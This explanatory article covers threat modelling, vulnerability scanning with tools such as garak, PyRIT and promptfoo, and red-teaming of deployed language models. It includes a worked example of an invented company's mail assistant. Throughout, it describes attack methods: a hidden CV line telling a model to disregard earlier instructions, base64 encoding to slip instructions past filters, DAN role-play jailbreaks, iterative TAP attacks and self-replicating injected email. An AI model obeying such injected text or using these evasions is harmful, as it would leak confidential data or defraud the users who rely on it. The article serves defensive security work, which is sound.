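# Threat modelling, vulnerability scanning and red-teaming as a repeating security process for deployed language models

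## What are threat modelling, vulnerability scanning and red-teaming, and why combine them?

Threat modelling, vulnerability scanning and red-teaming are three ways of looking for weaknesses in a computer system before an attacker exploits them. All three are older than modern AI, and organisations now apply them to products that run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many of these products can also use tools and take actions for a user, such as sending mail or running code. A language model that can do this is called an *agent*, and someone who gains control of one can steal files or write to people in the user's name.

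A *threat model* is a structured account of what a system must protect, who could attack it, through which entry points, and what harm could result. The people who write it work from the system's design, including where text comes in, which tools the model can call and whose approval each action needs, and produce a ranked list of threats. Microsoft's guidance from February 2026 advises them to identify assets before attacks, and to include intangible assets such as users' trust and the integrity of an agent's actions. Researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean the risks under evaluation and the actions and information available to the adversary. An academic paper can state its threat model in two sentences, while a company's is a document that somebody has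 to keep up to date.

A *vulnerability scanner* is a program that sends a stored or generated set of known attacks to a system and scores the responses automatically. The user connects it to the system, chooses the attacks, and gets back a table of scores. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used open-source scanner of the same name. Its attacks are grouped into *probes*, each containing one family of attack inputs, such as requests in an unusual character encoding. A *detector*, which may be a simple keyword rule or a trained model, then checks whether each response counts as a successful attack. One run can send thousands of prompts. The program records every prompt with its response and verdict, and the final report lists the most successful probes first.

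*Red-teaming* is an open-ended search for failures in which people or trained attack models act as an adversary. A red team needs access to the system, a goal and time. It produces *findings*, which are reproducible failures recorded with their conditions, success rate and harm. Verma and colleagues compare evaluating a model on a standard benchmark to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering a bug and writing a new test for it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction from experience at Microsoft. It argues that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can explore a new capability and help work out what the harm would be.

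### Where they come from

Red-teaming has the longest history of the three. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US government, studied human judgement by running simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three manual games partly to study how decisions in a game compare with those in a real crisis.

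The method reached computing when many users began to share one machine over communication lines. By the 1970s, government and industry were sponsoring "tiger teams" to break into these machines, and the teams nearly always succeeded. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up red teams in the 1980s to assess classified systems.

Threat modelling and scanning come from software security. In 1994 Edward Amoroso proposed drawing the threats to a system as a tree, and in 1998 Bruce Schneier published an analysis using "attack trees", with the attacker's goal at the root and the possible ways to reach it at the leaves. A year later two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, wrote STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that is still among the best known. Scanners appeared at about the same time. Dan Farmer, then a student at Purdue University,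 started work in 1989 on COPS, a bundle of small programs that each checked one part of a Unix system, such as file permissions or weak passwords. The garak scanner belongs to this tradition and is modelled on Nmap, a program that sends packets to a network and analyses what comes back.

Few people in AI outside military and security circles had heard of red-teaming when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming has become narrower than the military practice. A military red team questioned the assumptions behind a plan while there was still time to change it, whereas most AI red teams look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the people, software and procedures around it. This criticism applies less to Microsoft's team, because Bullwinkel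 and colleagues report many operations against complete applications. But even that team's job is to identify risks in products, and the product teams decide what to do about them.

### What a language model changes

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, if a web form passes a visitor's name to a database through a *parameterised query*, the database treats the name as data and never runs it as a command, whatever the visitor typed. Where programmers neglected this, attackers could type commands into the form and the database would run them. This flaw is called SQL injection, after the database language SQL.

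A language model has no such separation. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the model reads all arrive in one stream of text, the *prompt*, and the model predicts a continuation of the whole. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated text in the CV as an instruction instead of as data to be scored.

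This is *prompt injection*, an attack that uses text to make a model follow the attacker's instructions. The CV is an example of *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and needs no access to the system. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model produce content or behaviour its developer has forbidden. The term overlaps with *injection*, and writers mix the two up. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) distinguish a jailbreak, which breaks the model's safety policy, from an injection, which causes the model or application to treat the attacker's content as instructions. An attacker may use an injection to jailbreak a model, but also to steal data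 or misuse a tool. The individual steps can look harmless; forwarding an email, for example, violates no content policy. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user, whereas an indirect injection typically makes the system act against a user who has done nothing wrong.

Developers try to stop both with *guardrails*, which are rules, filters or classifiers placed in or around a model to block forbidden inputs, outputs or actions. David C argues that guardrails impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Filters for known attack phrases are especially weak because an attacker can keep rewording the same request, so a fixed set of guardrails is not enough. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keeping language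 models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Testers are therefore estimating how much risk is left, and there may be no final patch after which they can stop.

Chance complicates the estimate because language models commonly choose each next piece of text with some randomness. Microsoft's guidance warns that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose a malicious email succeeds against a system once in 50 tries on average. A tester who sends it once will probably miss the flaw, and one who sends it 50 times still has about a 36% chance of missing it (0.98^50), if the tries are independent. An attacker who sends it 200 times has roughly a 98% chance of at least one success. Testers therefore report an *attack success rate*, which means little without its denominator. In this example, the rate is 2% of attempts, but 64% of attacked tasks if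 the attacker gets 50 attempts at each task and needs only one success.

The model itself can also change while the application's own code stays the same. Most companies that build on a language model rent it from a developer, who replaces it with newer versions. Derczynski and colleagues note that developers update deployed models while they are live, sometimes from one day to the next, so an attack that failed last month may work now, or the reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a system which passes a red-team evaluation at launch may fail it after a model upgrade. Microsoft, in a separate account of its development rules for AI, adds that model updates, new tools and changing agent behaviour outpace traditional review. Changes to ordinary software usually leave a trace in code that somebody can read. Nobody can read a new set of model weights, the billions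 of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, in the same way, so the owner has to test again.

### What each activity misses on its own

A threat model is a set of informed guesses until somebody tests it by attacking the system. A company may rank malicious email as its top threat without knowing whether its software would obey one in two such messages or one in ten thousand. A threat model can also be wrong about how the system works. Microsoft urges teams to model the product as it operates, because design documents simplify it. It says many teams see failures in the gaps between components, where people assumed there was a control but nobody enforced it.

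Scans have the opposite problem, in that they produce plenty of evidence but only about attacks that somebody has already thought of. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards agency NIST, explains the problem for network scanners, which find weaknesses that exist in isolation. Several minor weaknesses can add up to a serious one, and a scanner that rates each of them as low risk leaves the assessor "falsely confident". The problem is worse for language models because their possible inputs include all of human language and more. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a probe with a fixed plan covers little of that space and that a keyword detector recognises only the one issue it was written for. They added probes that adapt to the target's responses, which improves coverage. The scores also need careful interpretation, because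 *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the detector alone can substantially change the reported success rate.

A red team that avoids both limits can still waste its time. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend choosing targets by starting from the harm an attack could do and working backwards, and by considering what the model is capable of. For example, large models can often read base64, an encoding that turns ordinary words into strings of letters and digits, and an attacker can use it to slip instructions past a filter. A smaller model may not understand base64 at all, so days spent on such attacks would reveal nothing. A team that attacks only the bare model may also waste its time, because its successes may not carry over to the finished product, where other components can block the attacks, and it will miss flaws in those components.

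Threat modelling, scanning and red-teaming are worth combining because each supplies what another lacks. A threat model helps the person running a scanner choose probes that match the system's real entry points and decide what counts as a failure. Derczynski and colleagues argue that an attack presupposes an explicit policy about what the application is for. For example, sending a price list to a stranger is a leak at one company and ordinary sales work at another. The scan then covers known attacks with little effort, so the red team can spend its time on the rest. Findings go back into the threat model and change how it ranks threats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents the activities as parts of a similar process, repeated for as long as the system is in use.

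A serious objection is that giving the red team a threat model might narrow its search as much as improve it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red-teaming is episodic and that threat models written at design time limit its coverage, so it always lags behind attacks that emerge only in live use. Letting the team test for threats outside the threat model, and correcting the threat model afterwards, partly answers this. But it doesn't help with attacks nobody on the team imagines. For those, the paper's remedy of continuously monitoring the running system seems right, and testing before release cannot replace it.

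Engineers may respond to a discovered flaw by adding a guardrail, narrowing permissions, or using *adversarial training*, which is further training on attacks so that the model learns to resist them. They keep the original attack as a *regression test*, an automatic test that every later version must pass. Checking whether the defence stops more than that one attack requires an *adaptive attack*, which is revised in response to the defence. In *purple-teaming*, attackers and defenders (the red and blue teams) work together, turn each attack they find into a defence, and test again. People outside the organisation also find flaws, and under *coordinated disclosure* they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish after an agreed time.

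### An example: the mail assistant

An invented engineering company has 400 employees, who all use the same assistant. The assistant runs on a language model that the company rents from an outside developer, who releases a new version every few months. The company's engineers wrote standing instructions that appear at the top of every prompt and tell the model to help the employee with the task and keep confidential documents inside the company. An employee starts each task by typing a request, and the model can then use three tools. The mail tool reads the employee's inbox, including attachments and messages from strangers. The search tool looks through the company's shared documents and returns the text of any file the employee has permission to open. The sending tool sends messages from the employee's address to anyone inside or outside the company, without waiting for the employee's approval.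 The assistant cannot delete mail, change documents or run code. It keeps no memory between tasks, and the company logs every use of a tool.

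## How does a threat model decide what to test?

Security engineers often organise a threat model around four questions from the specialist Adam Shostack: what they are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies these questions to products built on language models in *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*. The description of the mail assistant answers most of the first question. AWS also asks for a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that this diagram needs only four kinds of element: outside people or systems, processes, stores of data, and the flows between them. An analyst then asks what could go wrong at each element. For ordinary software, analysts often work from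 STRIDE, whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

### Assets, prompts and entry points

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, starts with assets because teams tend to neglect the abstract ones, where Microsoft thinks failures do the most lasting damage. The engineering company would readily list its confidential designs. It might forget that messages from an employee's address are also valuable to an attacker, because colleagues and customers act on them believing the employee wrote them. If the company listed only files, it would miss the risk of payment fraud.

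The next step is to trace how the software assembles a prompt, which Microsoft treats as a security boundary in its own right. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the mail tool adds the text of each message to the prompt, and the search tool may add text from shared files. Anyone who knows the employee's address could have written the messages. Outsiders may also have written some of the shared files, such as a supplier's brochure that someone saved there, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes that text from the company's own.

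Microsoft advises teams to treat every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. For the mail assistant, that means messages, attachments and shared documents.

The team also has to write down what the attacker controls at each entry point. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, distinguishes five kinds of adversary:

- an outsider with no special access
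- someone who supplies content that the agent will read
- someone who tampers with its components
- an insider
- someone who has taken over a connected service

Verma and colleagues instead order attacks by the access they require, from typing into the application to altering the model's training data. A test needs more detail than these categories give. For example, a stranger who attacks by emailing an employee chooses the wording, the attachments, the time of arrival and the number of attempts, but cannot choose what the employee asks the model or read the model's standing instructions, and may never learn whether the attack worked. A test that lets the attacker rewrite the employee's request therefore measures a different threat, and a test that allows only one email understates the threat from this stranger.

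Microsoft also wants teams to set "never do" boundaries, meaning actions the system must not take whatever the benefit. It helps to write these so that a program can check them. To check "never leak confidential information", somebody has to judge every message. A better rule would forbid the assistant from sending text from a confidential file to an outside address unless the employee typed that address in the request. A program could check this using the files' labels and the tool logs. Engineers might also build the rule into the sending tool, so that it holds when the model is fooled. Microsoft says a team should rethink any feature it cannot defend without unacceptable harm to the people affected.

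### Should impact outrank likelihood?

A threat model usually lists more threats than anyone has time to test, so teams rank them, usually by multiplying each threat's impact by its likelihood. AWS says some organisations start with the threats that score highest on both, while others start with the control that helps against the most threats.

Microsoft thinks multiplying likelihood by impact doesn't work for systems at massive scale, because a behaviour seen once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. It wants to set priority by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the response, since people can review rare, severe failures case by case but frequent ones need automatic controls.

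The expected number of failures is the number of interactions multiplied by the chance of failure in each. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service with two billion interactions a day would have about 2,000 failures a day. Suppose the engineering company's 400 employees each give the assistant 20 tasks a day. At the same rate, those 8,000 tasks would produce 0.008 expected failures a day, or an average of one every 125 working days. The claim about thousands of failures is true only of very large services, but two failures a year would still be serious if each sent an unreleased design to a competitor.

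The usual method of multiplying harm by likelihood still works here if the analyst measures likelihood as the expected number of failures per year. Using the chance of failure per interaction makes the threat look too small because it leaves out the number of interactions. At $1,000 per failure, 2,000 failures a day cost $2 million a day, so the usual method also puts the threat at the top of the list.

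A better argument for putting impact first is that nobody knows the likelihood of an attack before testing it, while impact is easier to estimate because it depends largely on what the tools can reach. Suppose the engineers guess that a malicious email will cause a $1 million leak once in 100 years, an expected loss of $10,000 a year. The assistant also sends a message to the wrong colleague every week, and each mistake costs $500 to sort out, or $26,000 a year. Multiplying likelihood by impact ranks the misdirected messages first. The company can count those messages in its logs, but the once-a-century figure is a guess about attackers who choose their wording and can keep trying. If the leak is ten times as likely as the engineers guessed, its expected loss is $100,000 a year and it ranks first. Testing for the leak could therefore change the company's decision, while testing for misdirected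 messages would mostly confirm a number it already has.

Ranking threats by impact alone doesn't help distinguish them when an agent can write to anyone, because an imaginative team can attach a disaster to almost every threat. It also ranks small harms too low, even when they add up. It seems best to use impact to decide what to test first, then multiply impact by likelihood to decide how much to spend on fixes, estimating likelihood from measured success rates and a realistic number of attempts per year. Microsoft's shorter guide, *Complete AI threat modeling*, also has teams assess both impact and likelihood when they plan a response.

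### Working backwards from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team describes every threat in the same terms, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call an ontology. The *system* is the complete model or application under test. The *actor* is the person the team imitates, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent. *Tactics* are the stages of an attack, *techniques* are the methods used at each stage, and *procedures* are the exact steps that reproduce the attack. The *weakness* is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the *impact* is the damage the attack causes.

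Their example is close to the mail assistant. A scammer sends a hidden instruction to a program that summarises email, and the program shows the user a malicious link. The weakness is that the program doesn't separate instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware when clicked.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning from impact, the last item in the description, and working backwards. Impact depends heavily on where a system is used. The same model poses far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction. For the engineering company, one of the worst outcomes is a confidential design reaching a competitor. For that to happen, the sending tool must receive an outside address and text from the design. Before that, the search tool must return the file, and something in the prompt must supply the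 address. So the testers need to know whether the model will follow an instruction in an email to search for files, whether it will copy what it finds into a message, and whether the sending tool accepts any address. A team that began with a library of jailbreaks might spend the week getting the assistant to insult its user, which matters little here.

Dehghantanha draws such paths as a graph and labels each arrow with the attacker's technique and the conditions it needs. The graph also includes defences, so an engineer can see which one would interrupt the most paths.

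### What attack lists add

Working backwards, a team finds only the paths its members can imagine, so public lists of attacks help it find others. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of tactics and techniques used against AI systems, with mitigations and case studies. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) reports 58 techniques in ATLAS, six of them specific to language models. EC-Council, a security training company, gives a later figure of 170, though the two counts may treat sub-techniques differently. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity.

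ATLAS includes prompt self-replication, in which injected text makes a model copy that text into its output. At the engineering company, a malicious email could make one employee's assistant forward it to colleagues, whose assistants might do the same. Engineers who had thought only about files leaving the company could easily miss this attack. The catalogue also helps compare attacks. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS to find "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on.

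OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes much shorter lists. OWASP (2026) released its latest Top 10 for applications built on language models in August. According to SC Media, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, or giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, with hijacking of an agent's goal in first place. The mail assistant's owners need both lists. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, the applications list treats the model as a component of an application, and the agents list treats it as an actor with tools.

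OWASP's August ranking gives three quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to incident data. According to Invicti, the data covers 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the counts would be just as low if victims rarely noticed injections or if few attackers had tried them. Misinformation, by contrast, ranks low in the vote and high in the incident data. The order therefore depends a good deal on how much weight OWASP gives to opinion.

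Even a perfect ranking would describe the average application. The mail assistant has no memory and cannot run code, so attacks on those features do not apply to it. The most important fact about it may be that its sending tool works without approval, and no public list records that. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) applied STRIDE to several ways of deploying a language model and found that design choices changed the security implications.

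Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also found that three AI-specific methods identified different threats in the same system, a real product that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Three of the product's 10 processes used language models. The methods gave little help with supply-chain or human-centred risks. The researchers measured each method against OWASP's Top 10, so finding a threat specific to this product that was not on the list could not raise a method's score.

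### Starting from hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding hazards in complex systems, and STPA-Sec is its security version. The analyst starts instead with losses that the owner cannot accept and the hazards, or dangerous system states, that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what. At the engineering company, employees direct the model and the model directs the tools. Finally, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe and what could cause that.

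*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) examines whether each action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. For the sending tool, "incorrect" covers a message to the wrong person, whether the cause was an attacker or a confusion between two similar names. "Absent" covers an urgent warning that the assistant never sent, which an analyst starting from a list of attacks could easily overlook. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws, so one fix may prevent both.

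Being this thorough takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with five components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios to consider.

Walsh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried the method in a wargame about drones guarding a military base. A language-model agent and other AI components let one person supervise the swarm. The defenders used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections, while a red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version to plan attacks. The red team devised 21 attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one successful attack, the red team exploited a drone's rule for investigating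 ambiguous signals by creating such signals to draw it away from the real threat. The defenders had no protection against this.

Both sides used system theory, so the exercise cannot show whether STPA-Sec works better than a list of attacks. Some outcomes were also only judged on paper. Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical red-teaming could settle the result of an attack that used printed patterns to confuse the drone's vision model. Still, careful defenders missed about half of what a red team thought of, which strengthens the case for letting testers go beyond the threat model.

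The whole method would be a lot of work for a company with one mail assistant. Its engineers could start from assets and apply the six faults only to the sending tool, since nobody can reliably take back a sent message. They could then check the ATLAS and OWASP lists for anything they had missed.

### Threat models written by a language model

Threat modelling takes skilled people, who have to redo parts of it when the system changes. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose handing much of it to a language model. Their tool, ThreMoLIA, would collect design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models in a database, then give the relevant parts to the model with instructions for the analysis. Automatic checks would test the output's format and consistency and produce a "health score" for people to review. When engineers added a component, the tool would regenerate the threat model for the next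 review meeting. The evidence in 2025 was one informal trial, in which the researchers gave ChatGPT-3.5 a description of a simple application and it returned a question about which framework to use.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, more informative experiment on two applications whose makers had deliberately included 70 flaws in total. ThreMoLIA, now running on GPT-5, and Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, each predicted threats from the applications' design. An expert then counted how many known flaws matched at least one predicted threat. ThreMoLIA covered 65 and Microsoft's tool 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in one application's AI customer support.

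The 65 combines results from two prompting set-ups on the larger application, both of which included extra documentation. With only the diagram and basic description, ThreMoLIA covered 53, which is still well ahead. More seriously, the measure does not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool could score perfectly by predicting everything. Adamov and colleagues defend this by arguing that a system has no fixed number of valid threats, and say that an automatic check removes invented ones. But somebody has to spend time on every extra threat. The researchers were also testing their own tool, and they did not test whether it keeps a threat model up to date as a system changes.

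Other results suggest that a person should check the output. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes another generator and states that its models can invent threats or attack steps that do not apply to the system. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into STRIDE's categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable for threat modelling. For now, a generated list looks most useful as a second opinion for engineers who know the system.

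### From threats to tests

AWS writes each threat as a sentence that names the source, what the source needs beforehand, the action, its impact and the assets affected. For the mail assistant, one such sentence would be "A stranger who knows an employee's address can send an email with hidden instructions, which makes the assistant mail a confidential file to an outsider and harms the secrecy of the company's designs." This sentence provides most of a test, because the source and prerequisites determine the set-up, the action suggests the probes, and the impact defines what the detector should look for. AWS uses its own threats to create automated tests and to set the scope of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

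A scan suits a threat if a program can detect whether an attack succeeded. A red team is better when someone has to combine several steps or judge whether a person would be deceived. The table applies this to five threats, with the most harmful first.

| Threat and entry point | What the attacker controls | Harm | Present safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email or attachment makes the assistant send out a confidential file | Wording, timing and number of messages, but not the employee's request | A competitor obtains a design | Standing instructions; logs show the leak only afterwards | Scan with known injections and a dummy file containing a unique phrase; red team looks for new wordings and for leaks that disguise the phrase |
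| A stranger's email makes the assistant ask a colleague for a payment | The same, plus public knowledge of who works with whom | The company pays a fraudster | The colleague may become suspicious | Red team writes realistic requests and tries to spread them from one assistant to another |
| Instructions in a shared document change what the assistant does | The text of one file, but not whether a search returns it | A leak or a false answer that looks like company information | Permissions limit which files the assistant opens, but not what they contain | Scan repeats the injections inside documents; red team tries to get its file into search results |
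| An employee asks for salary files that somebody left open to everyone | The whole request, with unlimited attempts | Private data spreads inside the company | File permissions, if somebody set them correctly | Red team searches from an ordinary employee's account |
| The assistant confuses two people with similar names | Nothing, because there is no attacker | A private message reaches the wrong person | The employee may notice afterwards | Automated run of ordinary requests with ambiguous names |

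The salary files can be exposed without an injection or jailbreak, and a better model would not protect them and might even find them faster. The company has to correct the permissions. The other four threats all involve the sending tool in at least some versions. AWS suggests that teams consider prioritising a control that appears against many threats. Here, that control would be having the employee approve every message before the assistant sends it. An attacker would then try to produce messages that a busy employee approves without reading, which the red team would also be able to test.

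## What does a vulnerability scanner measure, and how reliable are its results?

Two of the five threats to the mail assistant call for a scan with known injections, hidden either in an email or in a shared document. The engineering company could run both scans with the scanner garak, which NVIDIA now maintains. The resulting score depends partly on the assistant and partly on choices built into the scanner.

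### One run of garak

A run of garak starts with a *generator*, which connects the scanner to the system under test. The generator can connect to a bare model, a web address or a Python function, so the user decides what garak tests. Connecting it to the rented model alone would leave out the assistant's tools, and connecting it to the chat box would test attacks from an employee, not a stranger. To test attacks emailed by a stranger, the company's engineers would have to write a small function that delivers each attack to a test inbox, asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and returns the reply and the tool log.

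A *harness* then runs the chosen probes through that connection. Version 0.18.0 of garak, the latest in early December 2026, has more than 190 probes, including famous jailbreaks, injections hidden in longer documents and attempts to extract a system's standing instructions. Optional *buffs* change the prompts before garak sends them, for example by translating or paraphrasing them.

Because replies vary, garak sends each prompt five times by default. Suppose a probe has five prompts, and five of the 25 replies are successful attacks. The attack success rate is 20% of attempts. But perhaps one prompt works every time and the others never do, or perhaps every prompt works once in five tries. To separate these cases, garak's *Reporting* page describes a measure called *hit@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries with the same prompt succeeds, averaged over the prompts. If a prompt succeeded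 *c* times in *n* tries, the estimate for it is

hit@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One success in five tries gives 20% for one try, 40% for two and 100% for five. So hit@5 is 20% for the system with one reliable attack and 100% for the system where every attack works occasionally.

Five tries would still usually miss an email that works once in 50 attempts.

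The detectors then check the replies. For example, the "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") jailbreak is a request to play a character without rules, and its detector searches the reply for a marker with the character's name. An *evaluator* turns these verdicts into counts, and garak reports two grades for each result, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One is based on the success rate itself, and the other compares that rate with the results of other recent models. According to garak's *Calibration* page, a system can get an excellent relative score and a poor absolute one if the other models did even worse. The engineering company should look at the absolute rate, because losing a design does just as much harm when other companies' assistants leak more.

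Combining many probes into one number can mislead even more. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) uses garak to compare three ordinary models with three related models trained to reason step by step. The test covered 35 probes in seven categories, with each probe sampled three times per model. The average attack success rate across the probes was 45.5% for the ordinary models and 42.5% for the reasoning models, so reasoning seemed to help a little.

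However, 17 of the 35 probes were versions of DAN. If each category counts equally instead, the same results average 44.4% for the ordinary models and 45.1% for the reasoning models, which reverses their order. The weighting matters more for the two DeepSeek models. R1, the reasoning model, is about 4 points safer than its ordinary counterpart by the first method and more than 8 points less safe by the second. Much of the difference comes from one probe, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompts. TAP succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against the ordinary model and 81.5% against R1. Someone choosing between these models for the mail assistant would learn little from either average and should look at the injection probes separately.

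### PyRIT, promptfoo and the question of independence

PyRIT, which Microsoft's AI red team developed, is a library of components for people who write their own attack scripts in Python. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes PyRIT's attacks over several turns of conversation. One language model writes a message, the target replies, and another model judges whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. This method would suit testing for the threat of a fraudulent payment request, where the tester has to adjust the story as the conversation develops.

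promptfoo starts from a configuration file. The user lists the system to test and the kinds of attack to try, and the program generates prompts and grades the replies. Engineers can keep this file with the application's code and rerun the same tests whenever the code changes.

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, complain that all three tools make users write code, set parameters and interpret output files. They have a product to promote, since they work for Dreadnode, which offers an agent to do these tasks. But Dheekonda also helped write PyRIT, and so knows the problem as a tool developer.

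On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying promptfoo. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents, and to continue the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from many providers and said more than 350,000 developers had used the tool. In November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed promptfoo as part of OpenAI, with an open-source licence and a release in October.

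TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, objected that developers had used promptfoo because nobody owned it, and that OpenAI had announced no barrier between the open project and its own product. A company that uses promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's model and a competitor's now relies on a test that OpenAI owns.

Promptfoo's code is public, so outsiders could find a grader that openly favoured OpenAI. They would find it much harder to notice if the maintainers were slow to write attacks on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, because there would be no code to inspect. The same concern applies to garak and PyRIT, whose owners also develop AI models. The purchase therefore seems a good reason to use a second scanner when comparing providers, but a weak reason to stop using promptfoo on one's own application.

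### How often are the detectors wrong?

In the second half of 2024, Brokman, Hofman and their colleagues at Fujitsu compared garak and PyRIT with two other open-source scanners, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. Jailbreak attempts against GPT-4o succeeded 55% of the time with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. These results do not contradict each other, because the scanners sent different attacks, but they show that a reported success rate of about half depended as much on the choice of scanner as on the model.

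The researchers also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the detectors, and found error rates of up to 37% in recognising garak's successful attacks. When one model said it was willing to produce unethical content, a keyword rule took the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. Another rule expected a colon after a character's name and missed a successful attack because the model had left it out. A language model used as a detector recognised that a reply contained harmful advice but marked it as safe because the reply also contained a refusal. Still, Brokman and colleagues found PyRIT's model-based detectors the most reliable of the four sets.

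garak has changed a great deal since then. In March 2026, Erez and colleagues, also at Fujitsu, tested version 0.13.2 in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Cohere's CommandA and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model. They turned the models' randomness down to zero and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies. They then scored the same replies twice, with garak's default detectors and with another language model, Grok-4.1, which had general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Of garak's built-in detectors, 82% were rules, such as searches for particular words.

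The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The disagreement rate ranged from about 1% to 97%. It was highest in "Misleading", which tests whether a model will support a false claim.

Disagreement does not reveal which verdict is right, so the researchers asked a third model, GPT-5.2, to judge the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and garak's default detectors 72%. The averages conceal large differences:

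| Attack category | Default detectors' agreement with GPT-5.2 | Grok-4.1's agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claims) | 2% | 94% |
| Requests for malware | 21% | 95% |
| Injections hidden in longer text | 89% | 91% |
| Reproducing memorised text | 88% | 79% |
| Controversial topics | 51% | 60% |

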